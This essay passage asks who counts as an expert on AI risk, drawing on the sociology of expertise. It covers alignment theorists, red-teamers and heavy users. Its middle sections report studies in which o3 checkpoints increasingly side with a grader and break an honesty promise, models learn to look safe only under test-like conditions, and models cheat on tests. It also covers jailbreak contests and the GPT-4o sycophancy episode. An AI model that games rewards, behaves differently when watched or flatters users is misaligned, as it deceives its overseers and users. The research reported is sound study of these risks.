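The latest count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author listed every technical safety organisation they knew of, found 67 still active, and estimated the staff of each by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its published research and then making what they called "an intuitive guess".

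Adding up the list's entries by category shows what the technical staff do:

| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research and training programmes | 190 |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| Security | 21 |
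| Theory, including "agent foundations" | 12 |
| Everything else | 48 |

The total is probably too low. The author counted only teams that work on safety full-time, leaving out company staff who work on it part of the time. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years kept rising as missed people were added, and estimated that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher for the same reason. The count is also more than a year old, and the technical field had been growing by about a fifth each year.

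The theory row is tiny. Agent foundations, the mathematics of goal-directed agents in general, was once the main work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on the list. According to the list, the institute's technical research ended in 2024 and it continues as an advocacy group of five. The labels apply to organisations, so they miss theorists who work at places that mostly run experiments, but theorists would still be a small minority even after a generous correction.

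Most alignment researchers run experiments on models, test them or study their internal workings. They have contributory expertise in that work, whatever other machine learning researchers think of its value. It is harder to say whether the theorists have contributory expertise. There are fewer of them, but they matter because many of the experimenters' ideas came from them.

### Does alignment theory count as an expertise?

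Speculative alignment theory consists of arguments and mathematics about systems that nobody has built. A typical argument is that training a model on rewards may produce one that cares about reward itself, and that such a model, if capable enough, would try to seize control of whatever gives out the rewards. Collins and Evans's work suggests several tests of whether people who make such arguments have an expertise.

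Alignment researchers have a community that trains newcomers. Beginners take courses such as ARENA, which teaches the engineering side of alignment research, or join fellowships such as MATS, which pairs them with an established researcher. They then argue with the rest of the community on a few online forums. The lack of a laboratory does not count against them. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) maintains that even purely theoretical physicists must immerse themselves in a group before they can contribute to it.

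The same paper distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could put into words but don't. Somatic knowledge is trained into the body, and Reyes-Galindo and Duarte extend the term to the skill of solving exercises at a blackboard. A determined person could acquire both of these alone. People can acquire collective knowledge only by living in the group it belongs to.

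Alignment theory seems to have some collective knowledge. Its practitioners have a sense of which objections their colleagues consider answered and which simplifying assumptions they will accept. For example, an outsider might write that a model wants to please people because developers reward it for doing so. Insiders would question that inference. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can learn to do whatever earns reward without having any concept of reward, and theorists have since treated the inference as needing a defence. Anyone can read Turner's essay, but it takes longer to learn when its point matters.

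Reyes-Galindo and Duarte add that when technically competent outsiders try to contribute without joining the community, its members tend to label them cranks, and trying harder makes this worse. This is evidence that a field has a real boundary, but not that its members are right about the people they exclude.

Nobody seems to have run an imitation game on alignment theory, but questions that would reveal an outsider are easy to think of. A judge might ask how to tell a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval only to avoid being retrained. Many good engineers would suggest a longer series of tests. A practitioner would recognise the answer Højmark and colleagues give, that the two models behave alike for as long as the oversight lasts.

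Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, uses the imitation game to decide what counts as an expertise. Wearing brown shoes does not count, because it takes no socialisation and anybody could pass as someone who wears them. Alignment theory would probably count as an expertise under this test, but astrology would too.

Standards of good work are patchier. In the mathematical part of the field, proofs are either valid or invalid, and established venues publish some of the results. The paper by Marklund and colleagues, one of whose three authors was at MATS, appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a long-running AI conference. But much alignment theory is prose, and theorists have no agreed way to decide whether a prose argument about a future system succeeds, or even an agreed vocabulary. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*,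 thinks the current terms for language models are probably poor and that this holds the science back.

### Experts in what?

Collins and Evans admit that they cannot draw the line between talk and practice for literary criticism. The line is also unclear for peer reviewers and committee members, whom Collins and colleagues class as primarily interactional experts, although their work plainly contributes to the field. Collins and colleagues suspect that the problem irritates philosophers but does no harm in practice.

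The view that alignment researchers have an expertise of their own is somewhat weaker for alignment theory, where contributory expertise is hard to separate from interactional expertise. In gravitational-wave physics, Collins could talk like a physicist but could not build a detector, so his expertise was clearly interactional. If the work consists of making arguments in the field's language, anyone fluent enough to make a good argument can do the work. That could include a philosopher or a journalist who has spent years in these conversations.

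Authorship doesn't solve this problem for prose theory. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe Duarte's study of laboratories that reconstruct past climates, where technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples without needing to know the science. The technicians are not credited as authors on the papers, whereas people whose contribution requires the field's language are. In prose theory every contribution requires that language, so the rule would count everybody who posts a competent argument as a contributory expert. It works better for the mathematical theorists, who can do something that a fluent talker can't.

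The other admission is more important. Collins defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into a specialist group, whether or not the group is right. Experts often disagree, so if the definition required them to be right, a sociologist would have to settle each dispute before studying it. Two gravitational-wave physicists who contradict each other can both be experts, and alchemists were experts in alchemy. Collins also includes economists who forecast inflation and unemployment with statistical models, though people argue bitterly about whether the forecasts are any good.

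This can be reconciled with the 2002 paper, in which Collins and Evans excluded astrologers, if being an expert differs from being useful to a decision. Astrologers are experts in astrology, but astrology is not a target expertise for any government decision.

Alignment theorists can be experts in the same limited sense. They can tell a minister with authority what the argument for reward-seeking is, which premises it needs and which objections its defenders find hardest. But someone could spend ten years mastering that argument and still be wrong about whether a particular company's next model will seek reward. The economists are a fairer comparison than the astrologers, because they too use mathematics and real data to reach conclusions about things that have not happened yet. The same limit applies to model builders, because belonging to their group makes them experts in building models,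 not in predicting what those models will do in five years.

### Skill and fluency

The remaining test is whether people can recognise failure, and sceptics press hardest on this one. A physicist who hangs a mirror badly will see noise in the data, but a theorist who reasons badly about a machine that does not exist gets no such correction. Other theorists may praise the argument, but they learned from the same people and read the same essays. Mathematics helps only a little, since a proof can be flawless and still describe nothing that any company will build. A sceptic can therefore grant the community, the tacit knowledge and the imitation game, and reply that a field that had only learned to talk well would have all three. Collins does not answer this objection, because he deliberately set aside the question of accuracy.

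Theorists have had an answer for at least ten years. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints a November 2016 essay in which Paul Christiano considered the possibility that people would build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how. He saw no excuse for waiting to work on alignment, because researchers might already know roughly what the system would be like. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks that learn from data and rewards, so he was at least considering the right kind of system.

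Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, offers a more recent version of this view. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it announced a shift from testing current models for scheming to studying how scheming might arise in later ones. It wrote that tests remain useful for suggesting hypotheses but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

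These are good reasons for somebody to do the theory, but they don't show that anybody is good at it. A city's need to know when the next earthquake will come doesn't mean anyone can predict it. The theorists have a stronger claim to expertise when they can point to a prediction that somebody has checked, and in 2026 they began to have some.

### Reward-seeking in the laboratory

Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2023 wrote about models that come to care about whatever produces their reward. Turner's essay gave reasons to doubt that training on rewards would automatically produce such models. For some time people could only argue about the question, because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

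Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated reward-seeking from following developers' wishes by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied, for instance, that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies the same task. In each case, a model that follows its developers' wishes should side with the leadership, while a reward-seeker should side with the grader. The researchers used documents because a model might not believe a preference stated in the prompt, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

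They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever scored well. This run included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
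|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar but less even trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless habits such as using double quotation marks. Later copies sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later copies were not just more suggestible. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

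So an idea that began in essays has now been measured, and the result could have gone the other way. In at least one case it did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study during an ARENA course, using Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to OpenAI's methods, and one null result isn't enough to tell which. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the o3 copies belong to OpenAI. Still, a person taking a course checked one of the field's prominent claims, got a negative answer and published the code, which suggests that the field can recognise failure.

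Researchers at mainstream conferences now run related tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports on language models trained in four controlled environments with loopholes in the scoring. The models learned, among other tricks, to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases, a model's normal score held steady or improved while the trick became more common. Alignment researchers say ordinary training does not prepare people to look for this kind of failure.

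None of this addresses the most alarming part of the theory. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to gain influence later. The second kind would have no reason to keep behaving well once its overseers could no longer affect it, and its behaviour at that point is what matters for a takeover. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* acknowledges the same gap. It reports that current models routinely cheat to score well, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases, but it calls its own analysis of how such motives might lead to people losing control "inherently speculative".

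### From arguments to equations

A second line of work concerns why training would favour reward-seeking. It started with verbal explanations and diagrams. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a selection process in which patterns of computation inside a model gain or lose influence depending on their consequences. It draws the causes and effects as a graph.

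*Physics of RL* turned part of this into a toy mathematical model. Suppose an AI can do well either through habits that each suit one kind of task or by reasoning about what will be rewarded. Training strengthens a habit only on the tasks it suits, but it can strengthen reasoning about reward on all of them. With enough variety in the tasks, such reasoning will become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so offsetting each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

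Teun van der Weij and six colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. The paper presents a general framework for breaking down a change in how often a model shows a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it. They wanted measurements that could test the "qualitative arguments that currently dominate the discussion", and they checked the framework on several models and training set-ups.

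*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average of w

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers flatter the grader, and training multiplies the weight of those answers by 1.5 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The average of w is 1.1, the covariance is 0.08, and the share of flattering answers rises by about 7 points, from 20 to 27 per cent. This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery, as long as it tends to occur alongside something the grader does reward.

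The researchers first tried this on a policy that was a table of actions and their probabilities. They rewarded a hidden quality of each action and gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched the curves. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned.

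The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation holds for any process of selection and so describes the spread of a trait accurately whether or not anyone predicted it. The hard part is predicting which traits will correlate with reward before a model is trained. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely is more valuable than the fit, because it could turn out to be false.

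The December paper also includes a notice that bears on its authors' expertise. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research put their names to the framework, but Apollo Research states that the broader judgements about the framework's role in reducing AI risk are those of its own staff, and that the other contributors may not share them. Researchers could therefore agree on the mathematics without agreeing on what it means for AI risk.

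A prediction contest could test whether alignment theorists have more than fluency. Before each new study of this kind, theorists and machine learning engineers with no background in alignment could write down what they expect it to find. If the theorists did clearly better over a number of studies, that would support the claim that they know something about AI systems as well as about arguments. If they did no better, sceptics would have the evidence they have so far lacked.

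## The view that red-teamers and heavy users have expertise without credentials

There is a good case that people who have spent thousands of hours using AI models, or trying to make them break their own rules, know things about how the models behave that the makers don't. Often these people have no degree in computer science and no job at an AI company. Someone trying to make a model break its rules learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, whereas alignment theorists can go for years without learning whether an argument was right.

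Even the people who build a model must test it after training to learn how it behaves, and much of that testing requires only a chat window. Engineers divide their time between code, data and computing clusters, while heavy users spend theirs with the finished product. The public also finds more uses for a model than any company could think to test. Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after working on more than 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) concluded that people can break a model without computing gradients, the quantities engineers use to train it, and called the human element of red teaming crucial.

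On this view, red-teamers and heavy users are like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, skilled but uncredentialed. People who hold it can mean that red-teamers have contributory expertise in finding failures, that long-term users are connoisseurs of what models produce, or that either group understands the risk of catastrophe. There is good evidence for red-teamers' skill and weaker evidence for users' connoisseurship, but neither ability makes someone an expert on catastrophe.

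### Alchemists on Twitter

The fullest account of the red-teamers comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some had doctorates, two had finished their education at high school, and one gave "self-taught" as their highest qualification. Some worked on company red teams, but most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

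They learned mainly from one another. They posted their results on Twitter, Reddit and chat servers, adapted each other's ideas and were careful to give credit. One interviewee estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy. Professional red-teamers from different companies had their own invitation-only chat group. One of these professionals described beginning with a framework from academic research, then starting over and doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months, which is direct testimony that amateurs knew something a company's specialists needed.

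The interviewees found their skill hard to describe and talked of intuition, magic and alchemy. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what their tools do, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". Most kept no orderly record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. Inie and colleagues asked people to share their screens and talk while attacking a model, a standard way to bring out knowledge that an interview misses. The researchers concluded that the craft depends on tacit knowledge.

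Red-teamers train one another through talk and share knowledge they can't fully write down, which gives them most of what Collins and Evans look for in an expertise. They did not yet have a settled vocabulary. Asked what they called the activity, six interviewees said prompt engineering and four said red-teaming, and interviewees also offered at least 18 rarer names, including "scrying". The interviewee who most liked the comparison with alchemy said it was a reminder that he was playing with things he didn't understand, and a red-teamer may know that something works without knowing why.

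The sample favours people who were prominent online, and one interviewee later helped analyse the other interviews. By the time the study appeared, many of the methods it recorded no longer worked on the leading models. Red-teaming has since become a more ordinary job. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked red-teamers in companies and universities the same questions, including how their managers looked after their well-being. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each, partly because observers have trouble getting access to the places where red-teaming happens. An hour-long interview can reveal only part of a practice, and people do not always judge their own skill accurately.

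### Prizes, bounties and jobs

Contests give better evidence of skill because the organisers count successes. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened a public platform called the Arena in September 2024. People compete there for money by trying to make models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of its contests, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute and the leading laboratories sponsored it. The organisers hid the models' names and rewarded competitors for the number of successes, for speed and for being first.

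Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Selecting testers by their qualifications in machine learning would have excluded this person.

Companies already select testers by experience. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new safeguard for bounties and asked applicants whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had done this kind of work before. Some self-taught testers have made a career of finding flaws in AI. SecurityWeek profiles Joey Melo, who tested companies' computer security for a living, taught himself about AI on the side and entered a hacking contest in March 2025 to learn more. He is now a principal security researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike. In an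 undated advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, July AI asks for "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers".

There is some reason to doubt that the skill is deep. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28 per cent of respondents said they had deliberately "jailbroken" a chatbot, or got past its restrictions, for entertainment, to explore its limits or to get information it had refused to give. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become "pretty competent" without years of practice. By comparison, Collins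 needed about ten years to learn to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist.

The complexity of the text is weak evidence, though, because a short message can be hard to find, just as a chess move that is simple to play can be hard to see. The speed of learning is a better objection, since it suggests that basic competence in red-teaming is much easier to acquire than competence in physics, but it doesn't account for the people at the top of the leaderboards. Matching the Melbourne lawyer, unlike lying in bed, is not something anyone could do at once.

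The work is also getting harder. In 2024 clever contestants could usually get past even the best-defended models within about a day. Companies have since made their models much more robust, and contestants now face agents that browse the web and take actions, which demands more technical knowledge. Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. Automation may further reduce how much of it people do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI built an AI system that attacks the company's models to strengthen them, and judged it too effective to release. If such systems come to find everything people can find, red-teamers will still have their expertise, but developers will need it less.

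Finding a failure is also different from judging how much it matters. A tester may get a chatbot to give medical advice it should have withheld, but it takes a doctor to say whether the advice is dangerous. Organisers of red-teaming exercises seem to know this. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine studies that used experts in the subject being tested, four that used expert red-teamers and two that used crowdworkers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics, that most testing is in English, and that the field has no agreed standard for a good exercise.

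### What heavy users notice

Most heavy users never attack a model. If they have expertise, it is closer to technical connoisseurship, like an architect's ability to recognize good tiling.

The best test of this view concerns a small skill, telling AI-written articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave 60 short non-fiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o, to five freelancers. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing and did little better than chance. On average they identified 57 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the human ones. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar habits, who did about as well. On average the five heavy users identified 93 per cent of the AI articles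 and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the human ones.

Nobody had trained the heavy users or told them when they were wrong. Their majority verdict on whether a model had written an article was wrong for only one of 300 articles. They knew which words models overuse, while the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. The researchers compiled the heavy users' explanations into a guide and gave it to two language models of the time, but it did not enable them to spot articles that another model had written and disguised as human. This fits the idea that the heavy users knew more than they could write down, although better models might now use the same guide better.

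Their knowledge did not always carry over to new models. One of the five caught every article by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17 per cent of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that none of them had seen before. When the researchers disguised the o1-pro articles, the same reader caught none. Confidence was also a poor guide to ability, since the inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the heavy users rated theirs at 4.4.

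Recognising machine-written prose is a very different skill from recognising a dangerous machine, and an episode at OpenAI offers evidence closer to the second. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff spend time talking to each new model before launch, in what they call "vibe checks". Some testers had said that this model felt slightly off, but they worried about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. The automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so the company launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

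The software developer Simon Willison (2025), whom Inie and colleagues had interviewed, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the trial overrule the testers. But these connoisseurs were experienced model designers on OpenAI's staff. The outsiders in the trial liked the faulty model, and OpenAI suspects that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the fault. The episode is therefore evidence for the judgment of people with long, attentive experience of models, but not for the opinions of users in general.

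It is also a single case, and people remember it because the testers were right. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that testers can convince themselves that one is good or bad. A company could check how good its testers' instincts are by recording every hunch before launch, including those about models that turn out to be fine.

### Activists and parents

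Two medical disputes help show when experience enables someone to make a technical contribution. In the first, AIDS activists in San Francisco objected to researchers testing new treatments in double-blind trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The activists learned enough of the science to propose workable alternatives. Researchers who had opposed them congratulated them, changed how they ran trials, and later gave some activists official roles. Collins and colleagues believe the activists succeeded because they had learned the scientists' language, though Steven Epstein, the sociologist who documented the campaign, objects to this use of the case.

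The parents in the dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine also had first-hand experience. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper in The Lancet that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, and many parents said they had seen their child's autism appear soon after the injection. Their observations could all have been accurate, but children get the vaccine at about the age when autism often becomes noticeable, so some would show signs soon afterwards even if the vaccine had no effect. To test for an effect, researchers have to compare large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and the evidence of that kind was already against Wakefield. By the time The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, many parents had refused the vaccine and measles had returned in many places.

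Red-teamers can establish that a safeguard can fail, because a single successful attack proves it. If a company tells a government that nobody can get its model to help with a weapon, a tester who left school at sixteen can refute the claim. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had roughly this aim. He wanted people to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control.

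A red-teamer can be in the parents' position when the question is what caused a model's behavior. Suppose a tester gets a model to announce that it intends to escape and harm people. The transcript is real and alarming, but the model may have a hostile goal or may just be continuing the kind of conversation the tester started. Settling this takes controlled experiments, such as the one Højmark and colleagues ran on o3, rather than more transcripts.

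Heavy users who have come to trust a model can make the same mistake in reverse. They know how it behaves in the situations they have put it in, with its current abilities and while its developers still control it. Arguments about AI takeover mostly concern what happens once those conditions end, and even thousands of hours of good experience are little guide to that. Assessing misuse risks also requires other specialists. A red-teamer can show that a model will answer a question about a pathogen, but a biologist has to judge whether the answer would help anyone make one.

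The red-teamers disagreed about the dangers. Offensive language got most of the press attention, but several of them worried more about misinformation and automated hacking. One called it silly to argue about whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots", since nobody knew how to prevent either.

### Virtual diversity

Collins and colleagues think the AIDS activists are a poor model for most outsiders, because very few people have the time and education to join a science. They argue that giving every group its own scientists would not solve the problem either, because even in a perfectly equal Britain, the chance that a sheep farmer's child would be on the particular team studying radioactive sheep is tiny. Similarly, doctors have seldom had the rare diseases they treat, and learn about them by talking to patients and other doctors.

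Collins and colleagues propose that one or two members of a scientific team spend long enough among the outsiders to acquire interactional expertise in what they do, and then bring that understanding back to the team. They call the result "virtual diversity", because the team gains the outsiders' perspective without adding outsiders as members, and they want the effort to become a norm of science. Their example is Siribinha, a fishing village in north-east Brazil. Researchers who immersed themselves in village life learned from the fishers when the fish spawn there, and discovered that the official closed season fell at the wrong time. Changing the season benefited both the fishers and the fish.

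They set three conditions. The group must have a rich language for its practice, it must let the visitors join its social life, and the visitors must be able to stay for a long time. They also warn against "virtual diversity lite", in which someone has a few superficial conversations and then claims to speak for the group.

AI developers are well placed to learn from red-teamers, who talk constantly about their craft, mostly in public, and welcome newcomers. The professional team that turned to Twitter in 2022 learned from them and went further than Collins and colleagues ask, since its members took up the practice themselves. Contests and bounties are weaker evidence that a company has learned from red-teamers, because its engineers can train a model to resist the successful attacks without learning how the attackers think. Hiring a self-taught tester helps by bringing in one outsider, but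 no company could hire someone from every group that uses its models.

Virtual diversity would matter most with ordinary heavy users, but there is least sign of it there. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that people with no training in attacking models can reveal uses and failures that expert red-teamers would not think of, for example in other languages and cultures. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. Anyone who had spent a few months among those users would have known this. The company had their ratings, but an engineer cannot learn from a thumbs-up what the person was going through or what they did next. OpenAI promised an optional early testing phase in which interested users could give feedback directly. Whether that amounts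 to more than the "lite" version depends on how long its staff spend talking to them.

An imitation game would be a fair test. The judges would be people who have relied on a chatbot for personal advice for a year, and a member of the developer's staff would try to pass as one of them. The same game would work with red-teamers, or with people who use a model mainly in Hindi or Portuguese. Nobody seems to have run one. A company could also provide evidence by naming a safety test it had added, or a launch it had delayed, because of something its staff learned from users, just as the researchers in Siribinha could point to the new fishing season.

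## The view that no theory should decide in advance who the experts are

Several prominent scholars in Collins and Evans's own discipline think no theory should decide who the experts are before a debate starts. In their view, disputes over who counts as an expert are usually also about what the problem is and who has power over it, and a classification drawn up beforehand can settle those questions without anyone noticing. People who favour model builders, alignment researchers or red-teamers, by contrast, all assume that a theory of expertise can pick out the right people in advance.

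In June 2003 the journal Social Studies of Science published three comments on Collins and Evans's 2002 paper. They were *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard; *Seasick on the Third Wave?* by Brian Wynne, whose research on the Cumbrian sheep farmers Collins and Evans had used; and *Constructing Expertise* by Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology.

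### Experts and political cultures

Jasanoff objects that expertise depends on a society recognising it as well as on what a person knows, and that societies do this differently. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) compares three countries. Americans look for professional standing and want science kept clear of politics. The British state relies on trusted individuals with a record of public service, whose judgement it regards as better than other people's. German committees try to represent every relevant part of society, often under rules set by law, and each member acts rather like an ambassador. The same toxicologist, with the same knowledge, could therefore be a leading expert in one country and a bystander in another.

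Each country's approach to choosing experts has a weakness. Britain's trust in a small circle of people considered reliable served it badly over "mad cow" disease in the 1990s. Once a German committee is complete, other citizens cannot take part. Americans keep accusing one another's experts of bias because they expect an impartiality that no adviser has.

Jasanoff thinks recognition matters more now because officials rarely ask questions that a single discipline can answer. They want someone who can weigh mixed evidence and give a balanced opinion where nobody knows the truth. AI takeover is a good example. When Christiano put the odds at roughly even, he was giving a judgement, which a listener can't check the way they could check a measurement.

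Jasanoff also describes an American case in which a dispute about scientific quality concealed one about power. In August 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed that outside experts review about 200 draft government documents a year under its supervision, saying this would make the science more reliable. Jasanoff thought the plan would transfer control from the regulatory agencies to the White House, and wrote to ask the office to withdraw it. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. The office revised the plan and cited her research in support, but only for the points that review practices vary and that fair review can build consensus.

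Jasanoff would rather treat experts as delegates who act for the public on assumptions the public can reopen. In another 2003 essay, she lists four matters on which citizens should have a say: how to frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how to learn from past failures.

### Who sets the question

Wynne thinks Collins and Evans misunderstood his work on the sheep farmers. They took it to be about who had the relevant knowledge, but his main concern was who had decided what was relevant. Wynne restates the argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), using genetically modified crops as one example. Officials call the dispute over the crops a "risk issue". Under that description, only knowledge of risk counts, so anyone who still objects appears to have misunderstood the risks. But people may object because of who will own the technology,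 or because they doubt that its promoters can predict and control as much as they say. By the time officials ask who is qualified to discuss the risk, they have already excluded these objections without a vote.

Wynne grants that scientists know more than other people about the technical questions they trained in, such as how likely a reactor accident is. But he thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide which questions a public debate should address. He accuses Collins and Evans of treating nuclear power as "only" a question of safety, as if parliament had already settled everything else democratically.

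Many farmers suspected that the Sellafield plant had caused some of the contamination that the government blamed on Chernobyl. One farmer Wynne interviewed had a brother and some neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and the local economy depended on it. His farming friends from further away openly blamed the plant when they talked to Wynne, but he knew that he was torn. An official who asked him only where the caesium came from would have learned little about why the answer mattered to him.

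### Where core sets come from

Rip objects to Collins and Evans's starting point, the core set of specialists. He would first ask how such a specialism came to exist and who protected it while it grew, which is a good question to ask about AI. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that a single philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. If donors had spent that much on studying how welfare offices use algorithms, that subject might have a much larger core set today. Donor funding doesn't make alignment researchers any less expert. But the number of experts on a danger depends partly on what donors worried about, so that number is poor evidence of how serious the danger is.

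Steven Epstein's objection comes from his history of the AIDS activists. In his account, they had both a command of the scientists' language and standing as the voice of patients, whose cooperation every trial needed. They combined moral arguments with methodological ones, and they took sides in an existing dispute among researchers about how strictly controlled a trial needed to be. On this account, the activists' knowledge counted once researchers were listening, but politics had helped them get that hearing, which a theory that looks only at knowledge leaves out.

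### How Collins and Evans reply

Collins and Evans replied in the same issue with *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003) and have defended the Third Wave ever since, largely by arguing that their critics are answering a different question. In the original paper, they asked why scientists' knowledge should give their advice special weight, and said they were only indirectly concerned with whether scientists deserve trust or work in trustworthy institutions. They conceded that the more urgent practical task was usually to stop certified experts from handing down judgements in secret, but they wanted a principle that would still limit participation once decisions had been opened to others.

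This is a good answer to the strongest reading of Jasanoff. If expertise were only what a political culture recognises, nobody could say that the culture had recognised the wrong people. The British government did not recognise the sheep farmers as experts in 1986. Collins and Evans can call that a mistake because they think the farmers' knowledge was real whether or not officials noticed it.

In a later paper, Collins, Martin Weinel and Evans blamed the hostile reception partly on their own confusing terms and their silence about the bodies that connect science to society. They also admitted that the first paper had "a covert politics but not an overt politics". They then proposed an overt politics, elective modernism, which holds that a democracy should choose to uphold the values of science and still leave policy decisions to politics. This answers Jasanoff in principle, but it doesn't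 settle who appoints the committee, which she would want to know.

The two sides still disagree about whether science and politics are different things. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, compare them to oil and water in an emulsion, which are hard to separate but remain two substances. They object to a lecture in which Jasanoff said that expert institutions exercise authority that is "political in the very same way" as that of elected bodies. Collins and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a parliament that can ban a vaccine still cannot settle by vote whether the vaccine causes autism.

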